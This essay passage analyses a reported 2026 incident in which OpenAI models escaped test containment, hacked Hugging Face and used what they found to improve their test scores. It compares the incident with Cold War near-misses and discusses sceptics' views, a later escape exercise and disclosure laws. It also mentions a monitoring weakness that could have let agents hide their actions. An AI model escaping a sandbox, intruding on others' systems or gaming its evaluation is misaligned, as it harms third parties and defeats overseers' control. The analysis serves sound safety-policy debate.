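### The intrusion into Hugging Face

AI now has a short record of incidents of its own. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with the usual safeguards against hacking loosened. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models broke out of a supposedly isolated environment and reached the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material related to the test, so they broke into its systems and used what they found to improve their scores.

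Hugging Face detected the attack and reported it to the police before it knew who was responsible. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* describes the disclosed damage as limited. The intruder reached several credentials and some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to its public models. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI later called the incident a warning shot and revealed that unauthorised message boards had been central to the breach.

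The attack by OpenAI's agents resembles the NORAD false alarm of November 1979. In both cases a test affected live systems, and the organisation had been told about the weakness. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer and not received one. The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack* cites a Financial Times report that people had warned OpenAI of a "breakaway hacking incident" after earlier tests. But NORAD's own officers and sensors caught its false alarm, whereas it was the victim, Hugging Face, that noticed OpenAI's agents.

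The incident was far from a catastrophe for humanity. The models were trying to get test answers, and much more would have had to go wrong for anyone to die. But it was closer to a disaster for a hospital or a power grid, since neither the developer's containment nor its monitoring had stopped the models from attacking a third party's computers.

### The sceptics' reading

Many security specialists saw the attack on Hugging Face as an ordinary security failure, though the intruder was an AI. The researchers quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* said the attack was loud, used old techniques and should have been stopped. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?* that getting round restrictions and breaking into servers is exactly what the test requires systems to do. He blames OpenAI's sloppiness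 rather than a rogue agent.

*The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026), by a law professor, makes the best case for this view. Klonick writes that OpenAI loosened its safeguards, misconfigured its containment, and then described the result as proof of how capable its models were, so its apology also promoted its products. She worries that legislators who accept OpenAI's account will choose the wrong remedies. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress proposed a law that would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. She prefers compulsory incident reports, independent audits and liability for harm to third parties, because the evidence points to "ordinary firms that cut corners".

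Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, agrees that the models had not developed malicious goals. But he told Scientific American that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task. One of Newport's readers similarly objected that a capable system pursuing a narrow goal can do great harm without malice.

The sceptics seem right about the cause but too relaxed about its implications. If the safety of powerful AI depends on companies being careful, a careless company is a reason to worry. Perrow and Sagan were also writing about ordinary organisations, and people could worry about Goldsboro without believing that a warhead had gone rogue. The incident is rather good evidence about how well one leading developer could contain its own AI systems, though only weak evidence that AI systems will turn on people.

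The Hugging Face incident is also unlikely to lead to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident does so only if it is large enough, AI clearly caused it, and people can't easily blame a human mistake or a fixable fault. The incident meets only the second condition.

### Learning from it

OpenAI promised in its safety policy to halt further development of a model with critical hacking abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* said the attack seemed to show such abilities and asked whether the promise now applied. OpenAI did not respond.

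In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time the company stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to escape. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

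The exercise complicates Klonick's July account, in which the models escaped "because someone left the door open", since nobody knew about some of the doors. Her warning about advertising still applies, because most of this information comes from OpenAI.

NORAD repaired the faults behind its 1979 false alarm, but had another from a different cause seven months later. By comparison, OpenAI's second escape came about ten weeks after the first. The company then acted much faster than the American air force had after Goldsboro, and gave up some progress in a competitive race to do so, though only 11 days' worth.

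Outsiders can confirm only part of this. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the published incidents were only some of the total.

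Governments have shown they can stop a company when they want to. Klonick notes that in June the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from the public, and that OpenAI delayed one of the two models involved in the July attack at the government's request. Keeping that model from the public did not stop OpenAI from testing it internally, and the attack began during internal testing.

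The commanders who kept quiet about B-59 prevented both navies from learning anything from it, and AI companies still have considerable freedom to keep quiet about their own incidents. New laws in California and New York require them to report critical safety incidents, but only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Booth reports that no law obliged OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, says the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure, before lobbying by OpenAI and others weakened it.
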